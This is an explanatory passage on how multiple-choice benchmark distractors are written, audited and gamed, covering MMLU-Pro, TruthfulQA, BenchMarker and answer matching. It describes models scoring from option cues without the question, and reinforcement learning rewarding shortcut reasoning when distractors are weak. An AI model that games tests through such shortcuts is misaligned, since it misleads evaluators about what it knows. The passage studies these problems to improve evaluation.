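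Some of the distractors may also have been correct. One of the paper's examples is "my collection of ___ pictures books and magazines". The key is "different", and the trained model's hard distractors include "various", which means the same thing here. The exam's own distractors include "old", which fits about as well.

#### What the validity figures measure

The study's estimates of how many hard distractors are invalid vary with who judged them and by what standard. The last column of the table shows how many items would contain at least one invalid distractor if each item had three hard distractors and errors occurred independently.

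| Judges | Invalid hard distractors | Items affected |
|---|---|---|
| Five learners | 1.6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 15% |
| Ten proficient speakers | 8.4% | 23% |

The learners' figure is low partly because Kang and colleagues asked them whether any distractor fit the gap *better* than the key. A distractor that fits equally well, such as "various", passes this test but still makes the item ambiguous. English learners are also not the best judges of such nuances.

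GPT-4o applied a stricter standard and rejected any distractor at least as suitable as the key. Its rejection rate may still be too low, because a smaller version of the same model had screened the training data, and the two models may miss the same errors. The proficient speakers are probably the best judges of the three. They also rejected 5.0% of the exam's own distractors, so the hard distractors were worse than the originals by this measure, but not by much.

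Training at least worked better than prompting. When GPT-4o checked its own hard distractors, it classified 16.9% of those written without examples as invalid, compared with 6.8% of those written with examples.

### From four options to ten

The best-known use of machine-written distractors is *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). By 2024, the leading models all scored about 86% or 87% on MMLU, so the benchmark no longer separated them well. *MMLU-Pro* dropped questions that small models found easy and added harder problems from other sources. It also used GPT-4 Turbo to write six more distractors per question, which raised the number of options from four to ten.

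In the first stage of the review, experts checked the answers and removed unsuitable questions. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro went through all the options and flagged distractors that might be correct, and experts removed the ones that were. In the final set of 12,032 questions, 17% have fewer than ten options. The average across the whole set is 9.47 options, so the questions with fewer than ten are missing about three each. GPT-4 Turbo's raw output evidently needed a lot of correction.

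In the second stage of this review, the experts looked only at what Gemini had flagged, so any correct "distractor" that Gemini missed stayed in the benchmark. Balepur and colleagues used language models to look for remaining faults and compared the results with those for MMLU.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Items with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Items with more than one correct answer | 10% | 22% |
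| Average accuracy of ten models | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Both faults more than doubled. The atomic number item, with "zero" as the key and "does not change" as a distractor, is one of those with two correct answers.

The audit doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo writes worse distractors than people do, however. The percentages count items, and an item with more distractors has more chances to contain a bad one. Suppose that one bad distractor is enough for an item to fail, and that each distractor in MMLU-Pro is exactly as good as one in MMLU. With an average of 8.47 distractors instead of 3, the expected rates are:

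- implausible distractors: 1 − 0.93^(8.47/3) = 19%
- more than one correct answer: 1 − 0.90^(8.47/3) = 26%

The audit found slightly less than this in both cases. The calculation is rough, because the two benchmarks contain different questions and the judges agree only moderately with people. But it suggests that the main problem was the number of added distractors, not their average quality. The effect on the benchmark's users is the same, since an item with eight good distractors and a ninth that is also correct is still ambiguous.

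Ambiguity probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy. If every item flagged for several correct answers had two equally defensible options, a model with perfect knowledge would score 95% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU-Pro, a fall of 6 points, but the actual fall was 16. The rest could come from harder questions, fewer lucky guesses or more tempting distractors, and neither study separates these causes.

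#### The same questions with more options

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, because 981 questions appear in both five-option and ten-option versions. A language model chose the five extra options from other questions on the same subject instead of writing them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% on the five-option version and 83.1% on the ten-option version.

Guessing explains very little of this fall. If the model knew 92.1% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 93.7% with five options and 92.9% with ten. The model got 115 questions right with five options but wrong with ten, and it chose a borrowed option in 102 of them. The order of the options also changed, so the added options may not have caused every error.

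Many of the borrowed options were probably correct. The score fell by 24.4 points on questions with apparently negative stems and by only 5.9 points on the others. For the negative stem "Which of these animals is not a mammal?", with "penguin" as the key, a borrowed "eagle" is also correct. The selecting model also had to pick five options even when no suitable ones were available. Bayram concludes that the lower scores are not evidence of a better test.

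Models also cannot reliably repair faulty items. Balepur and colleagues asked three recent models to rewrite items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common false beliefs, and gave them a list of each item's writing errors. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error.

### How researchers score a generator

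Most studies score a distractor generator by comparing its output with distractors people wrote for the same items. Some use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared words and phrases. Alhazmi and colleagues counted exact matches.

Word overlap is a sensible measure for translation because two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, but two good distractors may share none. It therefore counts "ammonia" as a failure in the item about H₂O. The few-shot prompt with five similar examples scored between 15 and 24 out of 100 for exact matches on the six collections, but these scores don't show whether the unmatched distractors were bad. An exam's own distractors are perfect by this measure, yet the learners in Kang and colleagues' study chose the new hard ones five times as often.

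#### A learned score

Ghanem and Fyshe (2024), in *DISTO*, trained a model to judge distractors without comparing them with human-written ones. It reads a passage, a question, the key and one distractor, and gives the distractor a score from 0 to 1. For good examples, they used distractors from seven reading-comprehension datasets. They made bad examples in four ways:

- They copied the key.
- They took a random distractor from another question.
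- They grouped distractors by features such as meaning, length and grammar, and took the least similar one from the same group. This turned "A tiger named benny" into "A midnight madness event".
- They had BERT replace some of the words. This turned "They focus on bible stories" into "They drew on the sand".

DISTO's scores correlated well with crowdworkers' ratings on a mixture of these good and bad examples (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). On distractors from five actual generators, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.75, so the score is much less dependable for some generators than for others.

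DISTO also ranked the five generators very differently from BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to human-written text. Their scores had a correlation of −0.69, and DISTO placed BLEURT's top generator last. Five generators are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a researcher who relied on similarity could easily have picked the wrong generator.

DISTO is better at detecting irrelevant distractors than distractors that are actually correct answers. The only correct answers among its examples of bad distractors were exact copies of the key, so it had no examples showing that a paraphrase of the key or a different correct answer is also bad. Leaving out the question only lowered its performance on the test data from 0.94 to 0.91, so its score depends too little on the question to be a reliable check of whether a distractor answers it.

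#### Comparing the effects on models

Another approach is to check whether new distractors affect models in the same way as the old ones. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama to write distractors and used it to replace every distractor in MMLU. They tested 21 models on both versions, with and without worked examples. The rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, and scores were about five points lower on average with the new distractors.

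This is reassuring for anyone who needs a rough ranking, but it is a weak test of the distractors. The models' scores on the original MMLU ranged from 24% to 80%, and with gaps that wide, the order would stay the same even with many bad items. Ambiguous items could also lower every model's score without changing the order, so the five-point drop doesn't show that the new distractors were better. When a question's key was "all of these", D-GEN sometimes wrote false options, which makes the key wrong.

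Byun and Choi's second measure is *entropy*, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to option *i*. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if the model is certain and 1.39 if it gives all four options equal probability. Good distractors should raise the entropy by making the model less certain, but a second correct answer does the same. A model that splits its probability evenly between "dolphin" and "seal" in the ambiguous mammal item has an entropy of 0.69, the same as if it split it evenly between the key and a tempting wrong answer.

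### Distractors as training material

Developers also use multiple-choice questions to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers many questions, and a program rewards it whenever it picks the key. If the distractors are weak, the model can find the key by guessing or elimination, and the program rewards bad reasoning.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, cut MMLU-Pro questions down to the correct answer and one distractor. They trained small models on these questions and tested them on questions with ten options. Qwen2 7B scored 47.0% after training with the distractor it had chosen most often, and 39.9% after training with the one it had chosen least often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 53.2% and 49.4%.

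The researchers then improved the distractors in a set of medical questions. In each of seven rounds, a language model wrote a new distractor, which replaced the weakest existing one if it attracted more of the trained model's errors. They report that training on the improved questions raised scores on five medical benchmarks by about three points over models without this training. The gain over training on the original questions was smaller, at 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama.

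Like adversarial filtering, this method selects distractors because they fool a model, so it also tends to select correct answers. In a sample of 5,000 questions, 222 had at least one generated distractor that meant the same as the key, such as "Vitamin B1" for "Thiamine". A separate check found and replaced these, but it looked only for options equivalent to the key, so it would miss an option that had a different meaning but also answered the question correctly.

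## Can the answer be guessed from the options alone?

In an options-only test, researchers remove the questions and ask a model to pick the correct answers from the options alone. If four options give no clue to the correct one, the model should be right 25% of the time. A model scored 27.6% on VCR, where the wrong options are correct answers reused from other questions. On RAVEN, a model could identify nearly every correct answer from the options.

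Chance can be too low a baseline. If the correct answer is B more often than any other letter, a model can beat 25% on a four-option test by always answering B. Researchers often compare the result with the *majority baseline*, the score for always choosing the most common correct letter. Luck also matters in small tests. On 100 four-option items, a blind guesser will score between about 17% and 33% in 95% of attempts. On 1,000 items, the range narrows to about 22% to 28%.

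The result also depends on whether the guessing model was trained for the test. A model that is only prompted is limited to what it picked up about exams in earlier training. A model trained on many of the benchmark's options, with the correct answers marked, can also learn cues specific to that benchmark. Chandak and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3 4B, guess on MMLU-Pro, and it scored 23% when only prompted and 41% after training.

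### Six cues in one item

The table shows six ways to write options for the stem "What causes the seasons on Earth?" Each version gives the key away differently.

| Cue | Key | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The tilt of Earth's axis relative to the plane of its orbit | The Moon; Sunspots; Ocean currents |
| Style | Mainly the tilt of Earth's axis | Only the Moon; Only sunspots; Only ocean currents |
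| Grammar | The tilt of Earth's axis | The Sun gets hotter; Winds change direction; Earth speeds up |
| Odd one out | The tilt of Earth's axis | Earth's distance from the Sun; How far Earth is from the Sun; How close Earth is to the Sun |
| Overlap | The tilt of Earth's axis | The tilt of Earth's orbit; The tilt of the Moon's axis; The wobble of Earth's axis |
| Frequency in texts | Axial tilt | Nutation; Libration; Apsidal precession |

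The correct answer is the option least like the others in the "odd one out" version and the option most like them in the "overlap" version. It has the most overlap in the second version because "tilt", "Earth's" and "axis" each appear three times. A prompted model has to guess which rule applies, but a trained model can learn which rule works more often.

The options in real items can be just as revealing. *BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, gives an example with the options "an abundance of fire", "absolutely zero snow outside", "a plethora of snow" and "frogs falling from sky". The key is "a plethora of snow", which shares the idea of snow with one distractor and the idea of abundance with another.

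Frequency is the least obvious of the six cues. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured it in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* by retrieving the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to all of an item's options together. They assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. Always choosing the option with the most passages beat chance by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points on four sets of exam and science questions with human-written distractors.

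The size of this cue depended on which language model wrote the distractors. On the science questions, the advantage grew to 14 points with distractors from Qwen3 80B. It disappeared with those from Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, where the most prevalent option was the correct answer about five points less often than chance. Benchmark designers may therefore be able to remove the cue by using a different model to write the distractors.

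People probably can't easily use a term's prevalence to guess the answer. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 people the options alone and asked which term the public would recognize most widely. Participants did not judge the more prevalent terms to be more recognizable, and in some sets they judged them to be less so. The study did not test whether language models use this cue.

### TruthfulQA's paraphrased answers

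TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common false beliefs, acquired its best-known cue by accident. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that TruthfulQA's creators originally intended it for free answers and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognize different wordings. The multiple-choice version then put one correct answer beside four or five wrong ones, many of which had the same meaning.

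This did little harm as long as researchers had models rate each option separately. Evans and colleagues write that it later became common to show a model all the options at once. If several wrong answers were paraphrases of each other, the model could avoid that group and do much better than chance. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

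Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has only one wrong answer per question, so there is no odd one out. But other cues remain. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of surface features, found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers are also slightly longer and more hedged.

A guesser that used only the negations would score about ten points above chance. Suppose it picks the option that opens with a negation whenever exactly one does, and otherwise flips a coin. If the two answers' openings are independent, it will be right 0.25 × 0.94 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 59.5% of the time, where 0.72 is the share of pairs in which both options or neither open with a negation. Chandak and colleagues' trained guesser, which could combine many cues, reached 83% on the revised version.

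### How models guess without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) used the options-only test on four models and three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag. Each prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples. Scores were significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. The highest score was 0.585, for Meta's LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where the correct option is a real ending and the wrong ones are machine-written.

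These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The attempts to explain the scores are still useful because the researchers tested three possible explanations separately.

A model might have seen the test items during training and memorized the answers. To test this, the researchers restored the question but made the options useless by replacing all four with the correct answer, leaving them blank, or removing them. Only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well, and scores exceeded the majority baseline in only one case, by a small margin. However, this test would miss a model that had memorized an answer's wording but not its letter, and such a model could still recognize the answer among real options.

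**Preferences for single options.** A model might also find some options likely whatever stands beside them, such as a famous name. The researchers showed each option on its own, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. They then converted the verdicts into a score comparable with the usual test:

- If the model calls the key and *m* − 1 distractors true, it scores 1/*m*.
- If it calls only distractors true, it scores 0.
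- If it calls nothing true, it scores 0.25, the same as guessing.

For example, a model that calls both "dolphin" and "penguin" true in the mammal item scores 1/2. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models with usable results scored higher with separate options. Their success there may have come mostly from recognizing the style of a real ending.

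A capable model might infer the question from the options. To test this, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as the ordinary options-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and better for three of the four models on HellaSwag. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the benchmark lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information.

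The researchers then read 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 had chosen the correct option on ARC this way. In 43 of them, at least one option answered the invented question, and about 18 of those 43 questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. In a similar sample of 50 failures, no invented question matched the original. LLaMA-2 can therefore sometimes reconstruct the question, but this explains only a minority of its successes.

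Models that reason at length before answering have made this guessing easier to study, because researchers can read the reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high lengthened its reasoning but improved options-only accuracy only slightly. Another model could predict the chosen answer from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. The researchers still treat the reasoning as "soft evidence", since it may not be what produced the model's answer.

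### What does a high score mean?

Chandak and colleagues consider a high score from the options alone a fundamental problem with multiple choice. They trained Qwen3 4B on the options and correct answers from several benchmarks, then tested it on new items. The last column shows the result after correcting for lucky guesses with the formula for estimating knowledge from a score.

| Benchmark | Chance | Trained guesser | Corrected for luck |
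|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, without the images | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, revised | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro has more than twice as many options per question as MMLU, yet its correct answers are easier to guess from the options alone, probably because a language model wrote many of its distractors. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, was made partly to reduce such guessing. Prompted models guessed less accurately on it than on HellaSwag, but the model trained to guess did better.

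These scores show that the cues exist, but not that a model taking the ordinary test relies on them, as Chandak and colleagues also point out. A *contrast set* can help settle this by pairing two questions that have the same options but different correct answers. In an example from Balepur and colleagues' 2025 position paper, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which option increases moisture. A model that looks only at the options will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Balepur and colleagues report that in an earlier study with such pairs, no model ranked highly because of cues in the options.

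#### BenchMarker's stricter measure

*BenchMarker* is based on the idea that some ways of guessing are harmless. It gives the example of a question with the options "soda can", "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine". A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink on the list, which is a shortcut. It might instead notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. Balepur and colleagues argue that a model that guesses in this second way has effectively answered the original question.

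They therefore had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options and then guess the question. A judge model compared the guess with the real stem. An item has a shortcut, by their definition, only if the models pick the key *and* the guessed question doesn't match the original, with a majority vote among the three. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. (The trained guesser's 83% on the revised version is a coincidence.)

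The judge is fairly reliable. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (84%). The measure's assumption that a matching question makes the guess harmless is weaker, for three reasons.

First, the model answers before it guesses the question. It could pick the soda can as the odd one out and then make up a question that fits that answer. If that question matched the original, the match would result from the shortcut.

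Second, the model may have memorized the question. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model trained on many copies of an item can identify it from its options. That would be a serious flaw in the item, but the measure would classify it as harmless.

Third, inferring the topic is usually not enough to find the key. Someone who sees "shark", "dolphin", "penguin" and "sea turtle" might infer that the question is about classes of animals, but it could ask for the mammal, the fish, the bird or the reptile, and nothing in the options favors one of these. The soda can item is guessable because its three distractors share a property that the key lacks. Knowledge of recycling helps a model use that cue, but the cue comes from how someone wrote the options.

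How much this matters depends on what the item is meant to test. If it is meant to test knowledge of recycling, a model that reconstructs the question has shown most of that knowledge. But an item meant to test understanding of a passage or picture has failed if a model answers it correctly without the passage or picture, however clever the model's reasoning.

The measure can also overcount shortcuts, because it includes lucky guesses. If three models guess independently at random among four options, there is a 16% chance that at least two are right. *BenchMarker* finds shortcuts in 12% of MMLU's items, so luck might explain most of them. With ten options, the chance falls to 3%, but the tool also flags 12% of MMLU-Pro's items. Luck is less likely to explain that result, although it could explain more of it if the three models tend to make the same guesses.

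Lucky guesses might also explain why the flagged items aren't easier. Ten models averaged 77% both on items flagged for shortcuts and on the rest, and removing the flagged items didn't change the models' ranking. By contrast, the items that models could solve from the options alone, for whatever reason, were much easier than the others. Neither 83% nor 6% is a good estimate of how many TruthfulQA items have a harmful cue, because the first includes knowledgeable inference and the second leaves out cues that happen to lead to the right question.

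The distinction matters for tests of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model, and take a score near 25% as a sign of success. If cues alone raised scores by 15 points, a model with none of the knowledge could still score 40%. The *BenchMarker* audit of 12 benchmarks did not include WMDP, so it doesn't estimate what a model without the knowledge would score on it.

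### Removing cues with trained guessers

Researchers can also run guessing tests while they build a benchmark. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about surgery videos. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model understands what it sees, so the guessers received the question and the options but no video. This *blind test* is easier for a guesser than an options-only test, because the guesser can also use medical knowledge to work out what usually happens in an operation.

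In the first version, one language model wrote the distractors. They were shorter and vaguer than the correct answers, which came from surgeons' narration. The researchers then had three other models write distractors, gave them correct answers to similar questions as examples of style, and mixed the three models' distractors at random. For comparison, they also reused correct answers from other questions of the same type as distractors. The table shows how often a guesser picked the correct answer without the video.

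| Distractors | 3 distractors, prompted | 3 distractors, trained | 6 distractors, prompted | 6 distractors, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 57.7% | 81.8% | – | – |
| Reused answers | 55.6% | 69.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Mixture of three models | 40.1% | 78.9% | 27.7% | 72.5% |
| *Chance* | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The mixture worked well against a prompted guesser but hardly at all against a trained one. Someone who ran only the prompted test would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Reused answers held up better against the trained guesser, probably because they come from the same source as the correct answers and have the same style. Perez and colleagues chose the mixture with six distractors because it had the lowest average of the two scores.

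They then discarded every item that any of several guessers could consistently answer correctly over five attempts. This removed 100,532 of 161,667 training items, or 62.2%. Repeating the question filters out random luck, but a guesser that keeps choosing the same one of seven options for no good reason will still be right every time on about one item in seven. Some of the discarded items were therefore probably sound.

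For the items in the test itself, the researchers trained a stronger guesser and tried up to 32 combinations of distractors per item until it answered wrongly. Its blind accuracy fell from 36.5% to 21.4%. Some of that fall is automatic, because they kept only combinations that this guesser got wrong. The blind accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, a model from another family, fell only from 23.2% to 22.9%. The procedure evidently removed cues that the stronger guesser had learned but had little effect on what other models could guess.

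Since this search, like adversarial filtering, can also select correct answers, surgeons reviewed the items afterwards. On the final 340 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.2% with the video and 31.8% without it. The score without the video was still more than twice the chance level. The surgeons who took the test scored 64.9%.

The filtering also improved training. A model trained on the unfiltered first version gained 8.7 points from seeing the video, while one trained on fewer than half as many filtered items gained 29.1 points.

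### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues argue for replacing multiple choice instead of trying to write better distractors. They propose *answer matching*, their term for checking a model's free-form answer against a reference answer. The model gets no options, so it can't use cues in them to guess the answer.

A model grading answers needs to see the reference answer. On problems from MATH, DeepSeek V3's agreement with the rule-based grader was 0.98 (1 is perfect) when it could see the correct answer and 0.72 when it could not. The researchers also showed a model one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct, which prevents comparisons between options, but agreement was only 0.43.

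For questions with answers in words, people graded 800 responses on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models judged whether a response matched the correct answer about as reliably as a second person did. Removing the options lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points and changed the ranking of several models. Testing 17 models this way cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

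Answer matching doesn't work for many questions, though, because they make no sense without their options. Without options, "Which of these animals is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers, and a grader with "dolphin" as the reference would mark "cow" wrong. After Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several answers, less than half of the original set remained, and it leaned towards science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague response or a list of several answers. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside, so that a high score on answer matching alone would raise suspicion.

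In their position paper, Balepur and colleagues agree that multiple choice should not be the standard format. They estimate that only about 7% of people's requests to ChatGPT involve evaluating or comparing answers, which is the skill that choosing an option tests. They propose replacing multiple choice with short free answers or with items in which a model must justify the option it chooses. But they would keep it for reading comprehension and for tasks that require comparing answers, such as grading or ranking.

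They also argue against dropping the multiple-choice format entirely, because asking people or models to judge open-ended responses is hard to extend to every subject, difficult to reproduce and easy to game. This argument is strong against judging by preference but weaker against answer matching, which, like multiple choice, has a fixed correct answer.

Their repairs for the remaining multiple-choice items vary in how well they deal with cues:

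- **Write all the options in the same way.** This addresses the cause of HellaSwag's problem. Reusing real answers, as VCR does, is the most thorough version.
- **Add contrast sets.** These don't remove a cue, but they show whether a model depends on it.
- **Change the scoring.** Besides penalizing errors, a test can ask for a probability for each option or let a model eliminate options until it is unsure. This discourages blind guessing, but a model that finds the key from its length is not guessing blindly and loses nothing.

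A designer who keeps the options can at least publish the options-only score next to the ordinary score, as Balepur and colleagues recommended in 2024. The results from *SUREON* and GoldenSwag suggest that this score should come from a model trained to guess from the options, since a prompted model can miss most of the cues.

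## How is it checked that only one option can be defended?

A benchmark can pass every guessing test and still contain items with two right answers. Filtering items by guesses can even favor these ambiguous items. To find them, someone has to check whether a competent person could justify each distractor.

### Why more options mean more ambiguous items

If each distractor has a chance *p* of being defensible, independently of the others, the share of ambiguous items with *n* distractors is

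1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2%, this comes to 5.9% of items with three distractors and 16.6% with nine. To keep the share at 5.9% with nine distractors, a writer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.7%.

Ambiguity also limits the score that knowledge alone can earn. If an item has the key and *d* defensible distractors, a perfect solver with no reason to prefer one of them picks the key with a chance of 1/(*d* + 1). Averaged over all items, the solver's expected score is

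(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹) / ((*n* + 1) × *p*)

| Chance that a distractor is defensible | Ambiguous items, 3 distractors | Perfect solver's score | Ambiguous items, 9 distractors | Perfect solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 98.5% | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 97.0% | 16.6% | 91.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 92.7% | 37.0% | 80.3% |

One vague stem can make several distractors defensible at once, so real distractors are not fully independent. For the same *p*, this dependence means fewer ambiguous items but more defensible answers in each. The scores in the table are also somewhat too low, since an expert can often tell which of two defensible answers the writer intended.

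### What people can check

The usual human check is to have other people answer the item and see whether they choose the answer marked correct. This shows which option they prefer, but not whether they could have justified another one. Several other checks test that more directly.

One check is to have an expert answer from the stem alone, then look for that answer among the options. If two options match it, one is probably a paraphrase of the other. If none match, the key may be wrong. If the expert can't answer at all, the stem may be too vague. But the check can miss a distractor that is also correct if the expert didn't think of it, and it doesn't work for questions that can't be answered without seeing the options.

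Another check is to have people judge each option separately. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) did this for 250 items in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. Half the items came from Social IQa, which is about social situations, and half from CommonsenseQA. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated more than one option of the same item, so the raters couldn't compare the options or work out which one the writer intended.

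In 22.4% of the items, a distractor had the highest average rating. In the item about Ash, who makes up for a failed test, "proud" averaged 4.8 and "relieved" 4.2, while the key, "accomplished", averaged 3.6.

Palta and colleagues also had people answer the same items normally, with all the options in view. The majority chose the key more than 87% of the time, so fewer problems showed up than with separate ratings. Some of the difference is probably noise. With five raters, one person giving a 2 instead of a 4 lowers an option's average by 0.4, which is enough to change which option rates highest when the averages are close.

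Noise can't explain all of it, though. The researchers read through the items in which a distractor had won and found a clear fault in most of them, usually an ambiguous question or an option that didn't fit the question. Most items in a comparison group had no obvious fault. People answering in the ordinary way also matched the key on only about 71% of the items in which a distractor had won, compared with 93% or 94% of the rest.

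The share of ambiguous items may be higher or lower than 22.4%, because that figure leaves out items in which the key narrowly beat another good answer and includes some in which the key lost by chance.

#### Independent reviews and adjudication

Reviewers should work separately and without seeing the key. A reviewer who knows that the key is "accomplished" can easily think of a reason for it, and one who hears a colleague's answer first may go along with it.

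When reviewers disagree, someone has to settle the matter, a step called *adjudication*. Palta and colleagues collected five more answers whenever no option led by at least two votes after the first five. This is a reasonable way to find the most popular option, but a vote of seven to three doesn't make the minority's option wrong. An adjudicator has to read the reviewers' reasons to find out whether an item is ambiguous. If even one reviewer makes a sound argument for a distractor, the item needs repair.

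### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers usually report how often their reviewers agreed, but the raw percentage can be misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two experts each flag 5 of 100 items as ambiguous, and only one item is on both lists. They agree on 92 items, the one that both flagged and the 91 that neither did. That 92% is only slightly higher than the 90.5% expected if each had flagged 5 items at random.

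*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Fleiss's kappa* does the same for three or more reviewers.

Jiang and colleagues had three experts check 102 items from BRAINTEASER, their benchmark of riddles and word puzzles, and reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.948. The experts rated 99% of the original puzzles and answers as valid, and rated 100% of the reworded versions and 97% of the versions in a new setting as consistent with the originals. With so few objections, even one or two disagreements would have lowered kappa noticeably, so the experts must have objected to almost exactly the same items.

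But Jiang and colleagues asked only whether the puzzle and its correct answer made sense, and whether the new versions required the same reasoning. They didn't ask whether each distractor was wrong. The cowboy riddle would pass this check because a horse named Wednesday explains the dates, whether or not two days in bed explain them too. The experts' high scores when they solved the puzzles themselves are better evidence about the distractors.

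### Re-examining MMLU

The best-known review of an existing benchmark is Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?* Fourteen experts examined 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects, and published the results as MMLU-Redux. For each item, they worked through these questions in order:

1. Is the question clear, and does it include everything needed to answer it?
2. Are the options clear?
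3. Does exactly one option answer the question?
4. Is that option the key?

The order makes sense because nobody can tell how many options are correct until the question is clear. Where possible, the experts also looked up the item's original source.

In one formal logic item, the key is (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and a distractor is F ∧ L ∧ ¬C. Both mean "F and L and not C", so they are equally correct. Other cases are harder to settle. An item about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013 has a key that agrees with one public source and conflicts with another. Some law items don't name the jurisdiction, so their answers depend on an unstated assumption that US law applies.

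The experts found faults in just over 9% of the questions they examined. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. This estimate covers every kind of error, including questions with more than one correct answer. Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions. Only four of these had more than one correct answer. In 33, the answer key was wrong, and in 14 the question was unclear.

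In the five subjects where Gema and colleagues measured agreement on whether an item was faulty, kappa ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic. This difference is expected, since an expert can prove that two formulas are equivalent but has to use judgment about a question on human behavior.

#### Did the faults change the results?

Removing the faulty virology questions moves Llama 3.1 405B, for example, from eighth to first among the ten models compared. Saying that it rose from 16th would overstate the change, because 16th is its place on a leaderboard of several dozen models. The new ranking is weak evidence about which model knows more virology, because four models share first place and, with only 43 sound questions left, one answer changes a score by more than two percentage points.

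Models usually scored lower on faulty items than on sound ones, but in law and formal logic they scored about as well or better. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the answer keys. This is plausible for logic, where it is hard to see how else a model would choose the wrong answer marked as correct. In law, a model could also choose the keyed answer by assuming, as the question's writer did, that the question is about the United States.

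### Can a language model do the checking?

Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. In 2024, Gema and colleagues asked four leading models, now well out of date, to find the faulty MMLU questions. The best setup found most of them but raised so many false alarms that its combined score was only 42 out of 100.

*BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, uses newer models and a separate prompt for each of its 19 item-writing rules. Each prompt defines the rule and shows three items that break it and three that don't. One rule is that an item must have a single best answer. An item that breaks this rule is a question about where you could get something that is made of wool but can't be worn. The options include both "fabric store" and "clothing factory", and either can be defended. The models read the stem as well as the options, unlike the inference filters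 that some generators use to compare options.

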